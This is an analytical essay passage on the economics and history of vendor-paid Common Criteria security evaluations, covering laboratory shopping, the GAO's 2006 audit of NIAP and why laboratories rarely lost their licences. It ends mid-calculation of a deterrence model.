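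The saving to the public is clearer, because vendors paid the laboratories and, from 1997, the certifiers. Those who ran the scheme also expected competition between laboratories to keep prices down.

These are good reasons for using commercial laboratories and charging vendors, but weaker reasons for letting the vendor choose the laboratory, since the certification body could have compared the bids itself.

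### The United States follows

In 1993 American officials announced at a workshop that the United States would join Canada and the Europeans in writing a single set of criteria, which became the Common Criteria. The *Information Technology Security Workshop Proceedings* record that the decision came from the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian standards agency.

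The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, also paid for ITSEC evaluations to see the European system at work. It commissioned them in both Britain and Germany for TMach, a secure operating system it was funding. Webber, who worked as an evaluator in this period, recalls in *IT Security* that DARPA cancelled the funding before the evaluations were complete, but still counts the project among the main reasons countries came to accept one another's results.

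The NSA then began to hand over its own evaluation work. Its Trust Technology Assessment Program (TTAP) replaced the programme that had graded products against the Orange Book. The agency's *Frequently Asked Questions (V4) Evaluation Programs*, last updated in August 1999, describes TTAP as an effort "to commercialize the evaluation" of off-the-shelf products at the lower levels of trust. Vendors would contract with an authorised laboratory and pay it for evaluations up to EAL4. For EAL5 and above, they still had to approach the government.

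In August 1997 the NSA and NIST founded the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), partly to make evaluation more efficient and to transfer testing methods to private laboratories. That autumn NIST published supportive statements from seven people in industry. Chris Byrnes of the research firm META Group said that some security products "flat out don't work" and that commercial buyers could not afford to test them all. John Pescatore of Trusted Information Systems, the company that had developed TMach, said he saw his consulting clients' strong need for thorough testing. A vice president at Tivoli, a software vendor, welcomed "efficient certification".

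Santosh Chokhani, who had written about the Orange Book programme in 1992, now ran the company CygnaCom. He hoped for good, affordable evaluations that would fit vendors' product cycles, but added that "more needs to be done". Ron Knode of Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) expected commercial evaluation to help customers connect their systems across borders, and called it a "WIN-WIN".

The statements show demand for testing, though several of the speakers stood to gain from it. CygnaCom and CSC became NIAP laboratories. National Software Testing Laboratories was pleased that the government had already chosen it for TTAP. MCI, the telephone company, said its own laboratory was available for such work. None of the seven discussed whether vendors should choose their laboratory.

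### The conflict-of-interest rule of 1999

A vendor entering TTAP asked one or more laboratories for proposals. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions (V4) Evaluations*, also from August 1999, the price, the schedule and "the nature or conditions of payment" were entirely up to the vendor and the laboratory. But before signing, the laboratory had to make sure that doing the evaluation would create "no conflict of interest or appearance of conflict of interest".

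The guidance gave no examples, but the British rules suggest the usual cases, such as a laboratory that had helped design the product, had advised the vendor too closely or belonged to the same company as the vendor. A rule against these is worth having because an evaluator who designed part of a firewall will be reluctant to find fault with it.

But the rule rested on the assumption that the fee was not itself a conflict of interest. Every laboratory in the programme would be paid by the company whose product it judged, and would probably want that company's next contract. If that had counted as even the appearance of a conflict, no laboratory could have signed.

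The laboratory also had to judge its own conflicts of interest. It sent the government's oversight board the vendor's name, the schedule and the evaluators' names only after both sides had signed. Britain expressly banned deals that depended on a certificate, but an American laboratory would have had to infer such a ban from this guidance's general rule on conflicts.

The American programme was stricter on vendors in one respect: a vendor that abandoned an evaluation would leave a public record, which it could avoid in Britain. When the government accepted a product for evaluation, it announced the product, the vendor's name and a target completion date. At the end it published the security target and a report containing the evaluators' analysis.

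On 29 August 2000 the government approved the first four American laboratories for Common Criteria evaluations under NIAP. NSA's *NIAP Approves First Private Industry Testing Labs for Common Criteria Evaluations* (2000) names them as CSC, CygnaCom, Science Applications International Corporation and TüViT, a Texas company that shared its name with one of the early German laboratories. Each had passed a review of its quality system, a proficiency test on the Common Criteria and an inspection of its premises. A vendor that wanted a NIAP certificate now had to contract with one of the four, and twelve other countries would recognise that certificate.

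## Choosing the easiest laboratory under the Common Criteria, 1998 to 2009

On 5 October 1998, officials from Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States agreed to accept one another's Common Criteria certificates. The Netherlands, which had helped write the criteria, abstained for the time being, according to IEEE's *Common Criteria News*. Australia and New Zealand joined next, after an assessment of their joint scheme (NSA, *Australia and New Zealand Join International Computer Security Product Arrangement*). On 23 May 2000, the Netherlands and five other European countries joined, bringing the total to thirteen (NSA, *Membership in International Computer Security Arrangement Increases to Thirteen Nations*, 2000).

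Recognition stopped at EAL4, the highest level that commercial products commonly reached, and a new agreement narrowed it further in 2014. The earlier agreement had 22 members by February 2006, according to *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. Some members ran no scheme of their own and only accepted certificates from those that did.

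The Common Criteria website lists the members' aims, which include evaluations to "high and consistent standards" and an end to duplicate evaluations. Ending duplication was much easier than achieving high and consistent standards.

The agreement also gave vendors more laboratories to choose from. Suppose Calder is British and wants to sell its firewall to an American agency. It could now hire a laboratory in Britain, the United States, Germany or any other member country with a scheme, and the agency would accept the certificate. A few months earlier, European countries had begun recognizing each other's ITSEC certificates, which gave vendors a narrower version of this choice.

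Each laboratory worked under its own country's certification body, so a vendor that chose a foreign laboratory also chose the officials who would check the laboratory's work. Those officials were the main safeguard against a lenient laboratory. Anderson and Fuloria describe an early case from the late 1990s, when French officials took a disputed specification for digital tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours, to an English laboratory.

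### Anderson's argument, premise by premise

Ross Anderson made the best-known case against vendor-paid evaluation in 2001. Anderson spends only a few paragraphs on it and leaves some steps unstated. With those filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. The people who suffer when a product fails do not hire the laboratory. The vendor does.
2. The vendor wants a certificate with as few questions, as little expense and as little delay as possible.
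3. Laboratories differ in how hard they make it to pass, and vendors can tell which are easier.
4. A certificate from an easy laboratory is worth as much to the vendor as one from a strict laboratory.
5. Laboratories need vendors' business, so they have a reason to become easier.
6. The threat of losing a licence is too weak to stop them.
7. Therefore evaluations become easier than the people relying on them would want.

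The schemes' rules establish who hires the laboratory, and nobody disputed that. The claim about what vendors want is plausible but a little too strong, because a vendor that expects a security failure to lose it customers or force emergency repairs has some reason to want its flaws found.

The argument depends largely on the claim that laboratories differ. The British principle of reproducibility, that every laboratory should reach the same verdict, was meant to prevent such differences, but the search for exploitable weaknesses still depended on judgement. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a study of evaluation failures by a former evaluator at an American laboratory, explains why this search is hard to standardise. The methodology can require an evaluator to search public sources, form hypotheses and test them, but it cannot prescribe the discovery of an unknown flaw, so the depth of the search depends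 on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. Patel thinks commercial pressure affects how evaluators use this discretion, but cites Anderson's work for the point and had little direct experience of vulnerability analysis, so this is more agreement with Anderson than new evidence.

Mutual recognition was the main reason certificates were equal in value. Once governments had promised to treat every member's certificates alike, a vendor could expect to gain little by choosing a strict country.

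Anderson's evidence is his own experience. He had been involved in a "half-dozen or so disputed cases", and the Common Criteria approach had not proved satisfactory in any of them. The laboratories seemed to him to have pandered to their customers, especially where the customers' wishes conflicted with users' interests. His account is worth taking seriously because he had seen the files. But people call in an expert when an evaluation has gone wrong, so his cases would look bad even if most evaluations were sound, and they cannot show how often such failures happen.

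Anderson also raises an objection that would hold even if the laboratory were honest. Suppose somebody forges a customer's digital signature, and the customer asks a court to order the release of the signing product's design documents. The court may be less willing to do so if the product has a certificate, which would leave the customer worse off than with an uncertified product. Anderson suggests that this helps explain why the Common Criteria appealed most to vendors whose products shifted liability to someone else, satisfied a duty of due diligence or impressed naive users.

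### What an easy laboratory is worth to a vendor

An invented example shows how strong the incentive could be. Calder has quotes from two laboratories and loses $30,000 in sales for each month it lacks a certificate. The strict laboratory charges $150,000, takes nine months and has a 40% chance of finding something that forces a $200,000 redesign. The lenient one charges $100,000, takes five months and has a 10% chance of forcing the same redesign.

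| Expected cost to Calder | Strict laboratory | Lenient laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| Delay | 9 × $30,000 = $270,000 | 5 × $30,000 = $150,000 |
| Redesign | 0.4 × $200,000 = $80,000 | 0.1 × $200,000 = $20,000 |
| Total | $500,000 | $270,000 |

Calder saves $230,000 by choosing the lenient laboratory. More than half of that, $120,000, comes from finishing sooner, and only $60,000 comes from the lower risk of a redesign. A manager who picks the faster and cheaper bid will therefore choose the lenient laboratory without having to want a careless examination, and can honestly say that leniency wasn't the reason.

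The table leaves out the cost of flaws that nobody finds. Suppose every redesign fixes a real flaw, and a flaw that stays in the firewall eventually costs $2 million, of which Calder bears a tenth and hospitals and patients bear the rest. The lenient laboratory is 30 percentage points more likely to miss the flaw. That adds 0.3 × $200,000 = $60,000 to Calder's expected cost, for a total of $330,000, still far below the strict laboratory's $500,000. For everyone together, the lenient laboratory costs $270,000 + 0.3 × $2,000,000 = $870,000, which makes the strict one a much better choice. Calder would choose the strict laboratory only if Calder bore more than about 38% of the loss.

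The result depends on the strict laboratory's extra demands being useful. If it asks for extra documents that nobody will use, as vendors said the NSA's evaluators did in the 1980s, the lenient laboratory is better for hospitals too, because they get the firewall four months sooner.

Two pieces of promotion give thin evidence of what laboratories and certifiers offered to win business. In 1997 CygnaCom's head hoped for good evaluations, but also for affordable and timely ones. Wurldtech, which certified industrial control equipment outside the Common Criteria, instead addressed the owners of power stations and refineries, who would bear the loss if the equipment failed. It urged them to "insist on Achilles certifications", its own brand. Anderson and Fuloria, who quote the slogan, also report that Shell agreed to push for Wurldtech's certification when it bought equipment. Yet even this slogan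 promised buyers that certification was a "NO cost effort" and did not mention how hard it was to pass. Wurldtech's choice of audience makes sense, because a certifier appeals to buyers when they can demand its certificate by name. A Common Criteria laboratory had little reason to appeal to them.

### When choosing your own certifier raises standards

Economists have worked out conditions under which this kind of shopping does little harm. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, study the owner of an idea or product who must persuade users of its worth and can choose who certifies it. They had bodies that set technical standards particularly in mind, but the logic extends to laboratories. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, restate the model in a simple form. A product is worth this much to its users:

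$$U = a + b + c$$

Here *a* is the product's known strength, *b* is quality that neither the owner nor the users can see, and *c* is any concession the owner makes, such as a lower price. Users adopt the product if they expect *U* to be at least zero. Concessions reduce the owner's profit, π(*c*).

Certifiers differ in how much they care about the owner. A certifier of friendliness α discovers *b* and endorses the product if

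$$a + b + c + \alpha\,\pi(c) \ge 0$$

When α is zero, the certifier cares only about users. As α rises, it passes worse products, because the owner's profit makes up for the users' loss. The owner picks a certifier and a concession, the certifier decides whether to endorse the product, and then users decide whether to adopt it. Users know how friendly the certifier is to the owner and discount its endorsement accordingly.

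The owner therefore faces a trade-off. A friendly certifier is more likely to say yes, but its yes may not convince anybody.

In an invented example that ignores concessions, a product's hidden quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10. A fairly well-regarded product has a known strength of −2, so users need to believe that its hidden quality averages at least 2. Its owner can use a certifier that passes everything above −6, because hidden quality between −6 and 10 averages 2. The product then has an 80% chance of passing. A less trusted product has a known strength of −6, so its users need an average of at least 6. Its owner must use a certifier that fails everything below 2, which leaves only a 40% chance of passing. The owner of the weaker product therefore chooses the tougher certifier, because a pass from an easier one would not convince users.

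This is the reverse of Anderson's prediction. If an unknown company wants hospitals to trust its firewall, and hospitals know which laboratories are strict, the company will seek out a strict one. A wide choice of certifiers helps the company find one strict enough to be believed. In the model, the owner's interests still differ from the users'. In the first case, a certifier that cared only about users would pass 40% of products, but the owner picks one that passes 80%, which is just strict enough to make the sale.

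Chiao and colleagues tested the prediction on nearly 60 standards bodies. Those friendlier to the owners of technologies demanded fewer concessions from them, and the link was stronger in fields with many competing bodies. Under the theory, the pattern can weaken or even reverse when there are only a few bodies to choose from. A friendly body may have to demand large concessions before users will trust its endorsement, while one that favours users asks for little to attract the owners of strong technologies. The sample left out bodies that had already failed, and writing standards is quite different from testing a firewall for vulnerabilities.

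Several of the model's assumptions also fail under the Common Criteria. A hospital could often find out which laboratory had evaluated a product, but it had no record of which laboratories missed flaws, so it could not discount a lenient one's work. Many buyers in the United States needed a certificate whether or not they found the laboratory convincing, because from July 2002 federal policy required evaluated products in systems that handled national security information. The model also treats each certifier's sympathies as fixed, but a laboratory can become friendlier to vendors to win its next contract. Another assumption fails if the vendor already knows where its product is weak.

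If buyers cannot tell certifiers apart, the trade-off disappears, because the friendly certifier is still more likely to approve the product and its approval is worth as much as any other. Anderson's argument and the Lerner–Tirole model are compatible. They differ only on whether buyers can see how strict a certifier is and act on it.

Government limits on vendors' choice of laboratory may not always help. In the working-paper version of *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, Lerner and Tirole find that regulation cannot improve on private choices for mildly attractive products, and that partial regulation does harm for attractive ones. Both results assume that users know their certifiers.

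*Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) models sellers who can try a second certifier without buyers learning that the first rejected them. Such sellers often start with the most demanding certifier and work their way down, as academics do with journals. Buyers then become suspicious of the lower-ranked certifiers, which gives sellers even more reason to start at the top. Britain also let vendors keep failures private, but its laboratories had no public ranking, so vendors had no prestigious certificate to try for and no reason to start with the strictest laboratory.

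### The vendor also chose what to test

A vendor could get an easy evaluation even from a strict laboratory by claiming very little in its security target, which sets the limits of the laboratory's work. According to Anderson and Fuloria, Microsoft's Windows NT was evaluated for diskless workstations, which were useful only as thin clients, terminals that leave most of the work to a central server. Few customers used Windows NT this way. Anderson and Fuloria give neither the version nor the date, so the case is hard to check.

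According to a study by Shapiro, summarised in *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), a later version of Windows reached EAL4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile. Few networks connected to the internet meet that assumption. In both cases, the laboratory could follow all the rules and still tell an ordinary buyer little about the risks of an ordinary installation.

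A harder problem arose in the late 1990s with Iceland's national medical database, whose promoters planned to combine the population's health records over the objections of most doctors. The security targets covered standard protections such as passwords and audit records, but avoided detailed treatment of *inference controls*, which stop authorized users from working out facts about individuals. For example, if a village has only one 43-year-old woman, a researcher who asks how many 43-year-old women there have been treated for depression learns whether she has. Passwords don't prevent this, because the researcher is allowed to use the database.

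Anderson and Fuloria write that the promoters also chose a laboratory with little relevant expertise to evaluate the security target. Anderson had published criticism of these targets in 2001, so he was a party to the dispute, and their paper gives only the critics' side. But an outsider can check the omission of inference controls in a document. These controls were the hardest part of the problem and the most important part for patients.

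Protection profiles could have limited this freedom, but vendors often wrote those too. *Assurance and Sustainability* mentions a 1999 profile for cash machines. Its sponsors had "elected not to include any security policy", and it missed many attacks that were well known at the time.

A security target can narrow the scope more subtly than by leaving out a component. Patel describes security targets that assign a function to the product's surroundings. Calder might declare that the hospital's own directory will check administrators' passwords, and the laboratory would then assume it does so properly. One such assumption may be reasonable, but several can leave little to evaluate. Patel blames marketing departments, which want to certify as much as possible, and consultants, who look for the smallest claim a laboratory can evaluate.

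Assigning laboratories at random would not solve any of these problems. A strict evaluator can refuse a misleading security target, but someone who bears the loss when a product fails has to decide what is worth testing.

### What Congress's auditors found in 2006

GAO conducted the most thorough official review of the American scheme in this period. Between May 2005 and February 2006, its staff visited seven vendors, interviewed laboratories, officials and two industry groups, and surveyed 24 federal agencies, all of which replied.

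By then, a vendor could choose any of ten accredited laboratories, up from four in 2000, and negotiate the price, which varied with the laboratory and the assurance level. The government reviewed each laboratory's accreditation every year, but GAO noted that accreditation did not guarantee performance.

NIAP, which ran the scheme, told the auditors that evaluators found software flaws in nearly every product, and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. One laboratory had found faults in the documentation of all 90 products it had evaluated. Six of the seven vendors said that evaluation had improved how they developed products.

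On those figures, the 127 products that NIAP had certified by February 2006 would have received between 250 and 380 fixes. This counts against any suggestion that laboratories simply approved what they received, but it is weaker evidence that they were strict enough. The average does not separate serious flaws from trivial ones, or one laboratory from another, and nobody knew how many flaws the evaluators had missed. A lenient laboratory could match the average by getting two easy problems fixed while missing a dangerous one.

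Vendors could also avoid fixing a flaw by removing the faulty feature from the evaluation, since they had to repair only the flaws in what remained. If evaluators found a flaw in the Calder 5's remote administration, Calder could drop remote administration from its security target, get the certificate and keep selling the feature. A hospital would notice the omission if it compared the published security target with the product it was about to install.

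NIAP would have needed the laboratories' records of findings, flaws and fixes to find out whether the scheme worked. The records existed, but NIAP had not collected them, and its officials cited the confidentiality agreements between laboratories and vendors. GAO accepted that vendors had secrets to protect but thought summary figures could be compatible with the agreements. Nine years after NIAP's founding, GAO concluded that nobody had measured the scheme's effectiveness.

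GAO's report does not discuss whether vendors looked for lenient laboratories, but the missing figures could have shown whether they did. If products from one laboratory had averaged half a fix each and similar products from another had averaged five, officials would have had a reason to look more closely.

Of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, 15 reported some benefit, and 11 said that having evaluated products available helped them decide what to buy. Ten also complained that the listed products were not the latest versions, and seven of those ten could not find the products they needed. Commercial laboratories had greatly increased the supply, from about 20 certified products in January 2002 to 127 four years later, but certified versions still lagged behind the latest releases, as they had under the Orange Book.

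The increase also strained NIAP's validators, who reviewed each laboratory's results throughout an evaluation. NIAP lost about ten of them in the 2005 fiscal year. Replacements needed one to two years of training, many remaining validators were near retirement, and the job did not attract new graduates. Meanwhile, 142 products were under evaluation, compared with about 20 in 2002, and five to seven more arrived each month. GAO worried about delays. Quality was also at risk, because a validator with too many reports to read has to trust the laboratories more.

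NIAP and the other participants defended the scheme on several grounds. Independent testing was better than relying on vendors' claims, and international recognition gave agencies more products to choose from, 247 at the time. The interagency committee that set the purchasing policy had told agencies that a certificate meant only that a product had met its stated claims, not that it was secure, and had encouraged them to read the security target before buying. An agency that disliked vendors' choice of claims could write its own protection profile. A product was also only one part of a system's security, along with training, procedures and sound design.

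This is a reasonable defence of what a certificate means, and an agency with good security staff could act on it. It is less useful to a buyer without such staff, who wanted a certificate to avoid having to judge the product. The defence also does not address how well the laboratories tested the claims. The Defense Department agreed with GAO that NIAP should measure this and said research into suitable measures had begun. It only partly agreed with a second recommendation, to hold training workshops, because NIAP was short of money and staff.

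### Were some countries easier than others?

By 2020 Anderson was willing to name countries. He writes in *Assurance and Sustainability* that people generally considered Germany "almost impossibly difficult" and the Netherlands middling, while Spain and Hungary let laboratories be lenient with vendors. An evaluation in Germany might cost three times as much as one in Hungary. He adds that nobody inside the system could say so publicly without causing a diplomatic incident.

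Anderson had followed these schemes for decades, and his account of their reputations may well be accurate, but he gives no data. His remark about diplomacy would explain why officials had published none, but it also makes the ranking hard to refute. The price gap proves little, because Germany and Hungary differ both in wages and in the products vendors bring there for evaluation.

Certificate counts offer a rough test of whether vendors mostly wanted an easy pass. If they did, the lenient countries should have attracted the most business. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) reports that the French, German and Dutch schemes had issued the most certificates, and Anderson rates two of those countries as difficult or middling. The certificates that Janovsky and colleagues collected came from 17 national schemes, including Spain's, but none was Hungarian. Anderson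 may have had in mind Hungarian laboratories working under another country's scheme.

The counts do not rule out that vendors chose easy laboratories, however. France and Germany have large smartcard industries, and a company may prefer a nearby laboratory that speaks its language and knows its products. Banks and governments that buy millions of cards may also know which schemes are strict and insist on them. If so, vendors would choose a strict one for the reason Lerner and Tirole give. Anderson credited a committee of European intelligence agencies with keeping evaluations of smartcards and similar devices honest for a while, but he thought much less of the schemes outside Europe.

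Schemes differed in their formal rules. The United States kept a certified product on its list for two years and other countries for five, according to *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022), which surveyed people who made and bought certified products. About 46% of respondents agreed that the countries where they sold lacked mutual recognition. If they were right, certificates were less interchangeable in practice than the 1998 agreement intended, and a vendor could not always take its business to the easiest country. But the survey came long after the period when recognition reached EAL4, and it did not ask about strictness.

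A better test would compare how often researchers later found flaws in products that different countries had certified. Janovsky and colleagues have assembled much of the data by matching 5,356 certificates to the main American database of software vulnerabilities. But smartcard makers rarely report flaws to that database, so a country that certifies mostly smartcards would look strict even if its laboratories were lax. A fair comparison would need similar products at the same assurance level, such as EAL4 firewalls from several countries. Better still, the certification bodies could send the same firewall, with known flaws, to a laboratory in each country and count the flaws each laboratory found.

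## Why laboratories kept their licences, 1991 to 2026

In November 2007 three Cambridge researchers wrote to GCHQ, the agency behind the British certification scheme, to ask whether the laboratories that had passed two card terminals would lose their licences. The terminals, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, were the two models most widely used in British shops, and the researchers had bought each online for less than $20. *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2009) reports that they could intercept a customer's card details and PIN on both, with tools as simple as a paperclip and a needle. A criminal could then make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and withdraw cash abroad.

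Both terminals had passed tests meant to rule this out. Visa's rules required a terminal to meet at least one of four conditions, and Visa had approved both terminals although neither met any. The conditions were that defeating the tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal, that the terminal would detect a bug that stole PINs, that planting the bug would take more than ten hours, and that planting it would cost more than $25,000.

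The Ingenico terminal had also passed an evaluation against a Common Criteria protection profile from APACS, the British banks' trade association. The relevant requirement, which had no dollar figure, was that the terminal detect a tapping device "with a high probability" or respond automatically in a way that kept the data safe. Anderson and Fuloria attribute the $25,000 figure to this profile, but the researchers' own account of the tests attributes it to Visa's rules.

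The researchers doubted that anyone could build a small, cheap terminal that met either set of requirements. If they were right, an honest laboratory would have had to fail every terminal on the market, and manufacturers would have stopped hiring it.

Cardholders bore much of the risk because European banks routinely told those who disputed a withdrawal that they must have been careless. Yet one court convicted a defendant of a fraud that used tampered terminals to take £2 million and could have taken another £16 million.

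APACS denied that the evaluations were defective. It said the attack was harder than the researchers claimed and not worthwhile for criminals, and it kept the terminals in service. It also refused to name the laboratories, because they had worked under confidentiality agreements. Ingenico and Visa did not answer the researchers' questions. VeriFone, which by then owned the Dione brand, referred the researchers to the other organisations. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson's *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities* reports that VeriFone would not name its evaluator either.

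A laboratory with a Common Criteria licence had evaluated the Ingenico terminal, but no certification body had reviewed the work. APACS itself had approved the terminal, based on a secret report. APACS said that only the certification body that had licensed the laboratory could revoke the licence, but declined to say which country's body that was. Outsiders therefore did not know where to complain, and every certification body could truthfully reply that it had not certified the terminal.

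Customers could punish a product's manufacturer but not the laboratory that had evaluated it, because they did not know the laboratory's name. After a tampering fraud in 2006, Shell withdrew chip-card terminals from its British petrol stations for some months. Their manufacturer, Trintech, sold its terminal business and left the market.

### The British certifier's reply

The director of the British scheme answered for CESG, the part of GCHQ that ran it. He first pointed out that nobody had applied to certify the terminals, so CESG knew nothing about them. Anyone could test a product against the published criteria, but the result had no official standing without certification.

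He then defended the scheme against the charge that laboratories would compete to be lenient. He agreed that competition could have this effect if nobody controlled it, and said that certification bodies existed for exactly that reason. He described several controls:

- The UK Accreditation Service assessed every laboratory regularly against ISO/IEC 17025, and also audited CESG.
- CESG took a direct part in each evaluation that led to a certificate.
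- Britain had only one certification body, so a vendor that changed laboratories still faced the same reviewers.
- Abroad, the heads of the national schemes talked regularly, and the schemes assessed one another.

The researchers' draft had suggested that agencies never withdrew licences because they feared undermining confidence in the system. The director replied that the researchers had given no evidence of this fear. He wrote that withdrawal was a last resort, and that the absence of withdrawals could equally well mean that "more elegant approaches" were working.

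He also answered a criticism of the 1999 cash machine protection profile, which had no security policy. As far as CESG knew, no vendor had ever based a security target on it, so it had affected no certified product. He described plans for reports on a product's remaining risks and for a European group that would write evaluation methods for card terminals, and he invited the researchers to a workshop.

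He was right that a lack of withdrawals proves little by itself. A scheme will have none if its laboratories all do good work or if it overlooks bad work. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how often certifiers had sent reports back, ordered extra tests or warned a laboratory, and whether the laboratory's work then improved. The reply gave no such figures.

The controls also varied in strength. A single certification body was a good safeguard within Britain, but a British vendor could take its product to a foreign laboratory and foreign reviewers. Accreditation did less to catch lenient testing, since it left most judgements about vulnerabilities to the certifiers. None of the controls applied to the Ingenico terminal, although a licensed laboratory had tested it. CESG could have asked each British laboratory whether it had tested the terminal, and asked its foreign counterparts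 to check with their own laboratories.

CESG objected when companies falsely called a product "Certified", but not when they called it "Common Criteria Evaluated". Few shoppers or judges would notice the difference. The scheme's own website had listed certified products under the heading "List of Evaluated Products", and its operators changed this to "Certified Product List" after the study came out.

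### What the record shows

Critics have often said that no laboratory ever lost its licence, but they began saying so later than some suppose. In 2001 Anderson complained of a "lack of sanctions for misbehaviour" but did not say that there had been no withdrawals. His textbook of the same year also complained that someone with solid evidence that a laboratory was incompetent or dishonest had no usable way to get it removed. He quotes this complaint in the 2008 edition, in the chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance*.

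The claim that no laboratory lost its licence appears in the later texts. In 2009 Anderson and Fuloria knew of "no instance" of it happening, however many vulnerabilities people later found in the products a laboratory had passed. They suggested that a serious scheme would occasionally make an example of a laboratory. Drimer and colleagues wrote in the same year that agencies appeared never to have revoked a licence, and in 2012 Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case. By 2020, in *Assurance and Sustainability*, Anderson wrote without qualification that withdrawal "never happened".

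Ross Anderson wrote or co-wrote all of these, so they are not independent of one another. "We know of no case" also means only that he and his colleagues had not heard of one, though Anderson had worked on several disputed evaluations and would probably have heard. CESG's reply is better evidence. The director of the British scheme had good reason to name a laboratory that had lost its licence, and he named none. He accepted that no laboratory had been "explicitly" removed, but disputed what that meant.

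The word "explicitly" means that laboratories may have left in less public ways, but only a removal for poor work would answer the critics. A laboratory can close, give up evaluation work or let its licence lapse. A scheme can suspend the licence until the laboratory corrects a fault, or remove it for something unrelated to the quality of its testing, such as a change of owner or a shortage of qualified staff. A country can also stop running a scheme, and Britain withdrew from the Common Criteria in 2019.

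Official registers often don't separate these cases. *Suspensions and withdrawals*, the register of the Dutch accreditation body RvA, marks each withdrawal or suspension as voluntary or imposed. Its entries from November 2025 to April 2026 include 14 withdrawals, 13 voluntary and one imposed, and two suspensions, one of each kind. The organisations include a police laboratory, hospital laboratories and certification companies, but none is recognisably a Common Criteria laboratory.

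The register is limited evidence. It covers accreditation rather than licences, in only one country, and does not include reasons. It also lists only current entries, so a laboratory removed in 2005 would not appear. But it shows that accreditation bodies sometimes act against an organisation's wishes, and that nearly all exits are officially voluntary. A laboratory that expected to be removed could resign first and be recorded as a voluntary exit.

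Officials can remove a laboratory for poor work. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Canadian Common Criteria program requirements and procedures for testing laboratories* (2025) sets out two grounds for revoking approval. The first is failing to meet the requirements and not correcting the problem within a reasonable time. The second is bringing the programme into disrepute, including through "poor performance of evaluations". Under the first ground, a laboratory will normally get a chance to correct the problems officials find.

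There is no known public case of a Common Criteria laboratory losing its licence for bad evaluations. For the years up to 2008, the head of a national scheme conceded that no laboratory had been explicitly removed for this reason. From then until 2020, the evidence is mostly statements by Anderson and his co-authors, which do not cover later years. A list of every former laboratory and why it left would settle the question.

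### Why a certifier might hold back

If a certification body removes a laboratory for careless work, buyers will reasonably question everything else that laboratory has passed. In Britain, that would have meant about 46 certificates per laboratory if the five laboratories had shared the first 230 equally. The certification body would also have to explain why its own staff had reviewed and approved those evaluations.

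The dispute over digital tachographs is the best evidence that officials thought this way. In the 1990s the European Union planned to replace the paper charts that recorded lorry drivers' hours with smartcards. *On the Security of Digital Tachographs*, Anderson's report for the British government, concluded that the new system would be "extremely vulnerable" to large-scale forgery of the cards and to manipulation of the system around them. The trade magazine Commercial Motor covered his warning in May 1998.

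Britain and Germany opposed the French proposals, which they considered insecure and which favoured French suppliers. By Anderson's account, French officials then wrote an undemanding protection profile and sent it to a British laboratory owned by an army software company that knew nothing about smartcards. The laboratory took the job without knowing that its own government opposed the profile, and passed it.

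British officials could now either accept a standard they thought was bad for road safety or attack the work of a laboratory they had licensed. They accepted the standard. Electronic tachographs began to replace paper ones about eight years later.

Britain had a diplomatic reason to discredit the evaluation, since it was already arguing with France and doing so would have strengthened its case. If Anderson is right about the motive, Britain held back because discrediting the evaluation would have damaged confidence in the scheme. He was hardly a neutral observer, however, since the government had ignored the warnings in his own report, and he does not quote any official on why Britain gave way. Britain may have had other reasons to compromise in Brussels.

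Diplomacy probably matters more when the laboratory is in another country. A government that criticised a foreign laboratory would also be criticising the foreign officials who reviewed its work, after promising to recognise their certificates.

A shortage of laboratories is another possible reason. Drimer and colleagues suggest that agencies did not want to drive evaluation work abroad, and Britain had few laboratories to spare. But the United States had ten by 2006, and the critics had not heard of an American laboratory losing its licence either. Scarcity may have made officials more reluctant to withdraw licences, but it does not seem to be the main reason.

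Secrecy explains why nobody could discipline the laboratory that tested the Ingenico terminal. It explains much less about why laboratories that test certified products go undisciplined, because the certification body knows which laboratory did the work and reads the full report. In those cases, secrecy keeps outsiders from pressing for action.

The evidence for legal risk is thin, and the critics cite no laboratory that sued or threatened to sue. A laboratory would have good reason to fight the withdrawal of its licence, which could put it out of business. It could also reasonably argue that competent evaluators miss flaws too, so one missed flaw does not prove negligence. Written grounds for withdrawal, like Canada's, should make the decision easier to defend.

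Finally, the officials who policed the laboratories also promoted the scheme. One aim of the British management board was to keep laboratories commercially viable, and CESG was defending its own work when it answered the Cambridge researchers. An agency that wants more companies to use its scheme will not want to announce that some of its past certificates are unreliable.

In the 2008 chapter, Anderson also considers laboratories "rather beholden" to the national signals intelligence agency, because it licenses them and their staff need security clearances. He gives the example of Britain's National Health Service, which was testing software to encrypt its network. GCHQ wanted software with key escrow, in which a third party holds copies of the keys so that the authorities can read the traffic. A Danish product without escrow cost £3,000 and worked. A British product with escrow cost £100,000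 and its supplier produced nothing usable, but a company with a laboratory licence evaluated the trials and reported the reverse.

Anderson did not know whether GCHQ had told the company what to write or the company had guessed. He names neither the company nor a document, so readers cannot check the story. If it is true, the power to license laboratories did influence them, but it made them careful not to displease the agency, which is not the same as making them examine products carefully. A laboratory that fears losing its licence may still see no danger in missing a flaw that the agency does not care about.

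### When the threat of withdrawal deters

A laboratory's managers may not need to expect withdrawal every time. They need only expect it often enough to make laxity a bad bet. Let *G* be what the laboratory gains from being lax, mainly the extra business it wins from vendors. Let *d* be the probability that the certification body detects the laxity, *w* the probability that it then withdraws the licence, and *L* the value of the licence, meaning the future profits that the laboratory would lose. The expected penalty is *d* × *w* × *L*, so laxity pays if

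$$G > d \times w \times L$$

Suppose laxity brings in $200,000, the certification body detects it one time in five, and the licence is worth $2 million. If withdrawal always followed detection, the expected penalty would be 0.2 × $2,000,000 = $400,000, and laxity would be a mistake. To find the break-even point, set the two sides equal:

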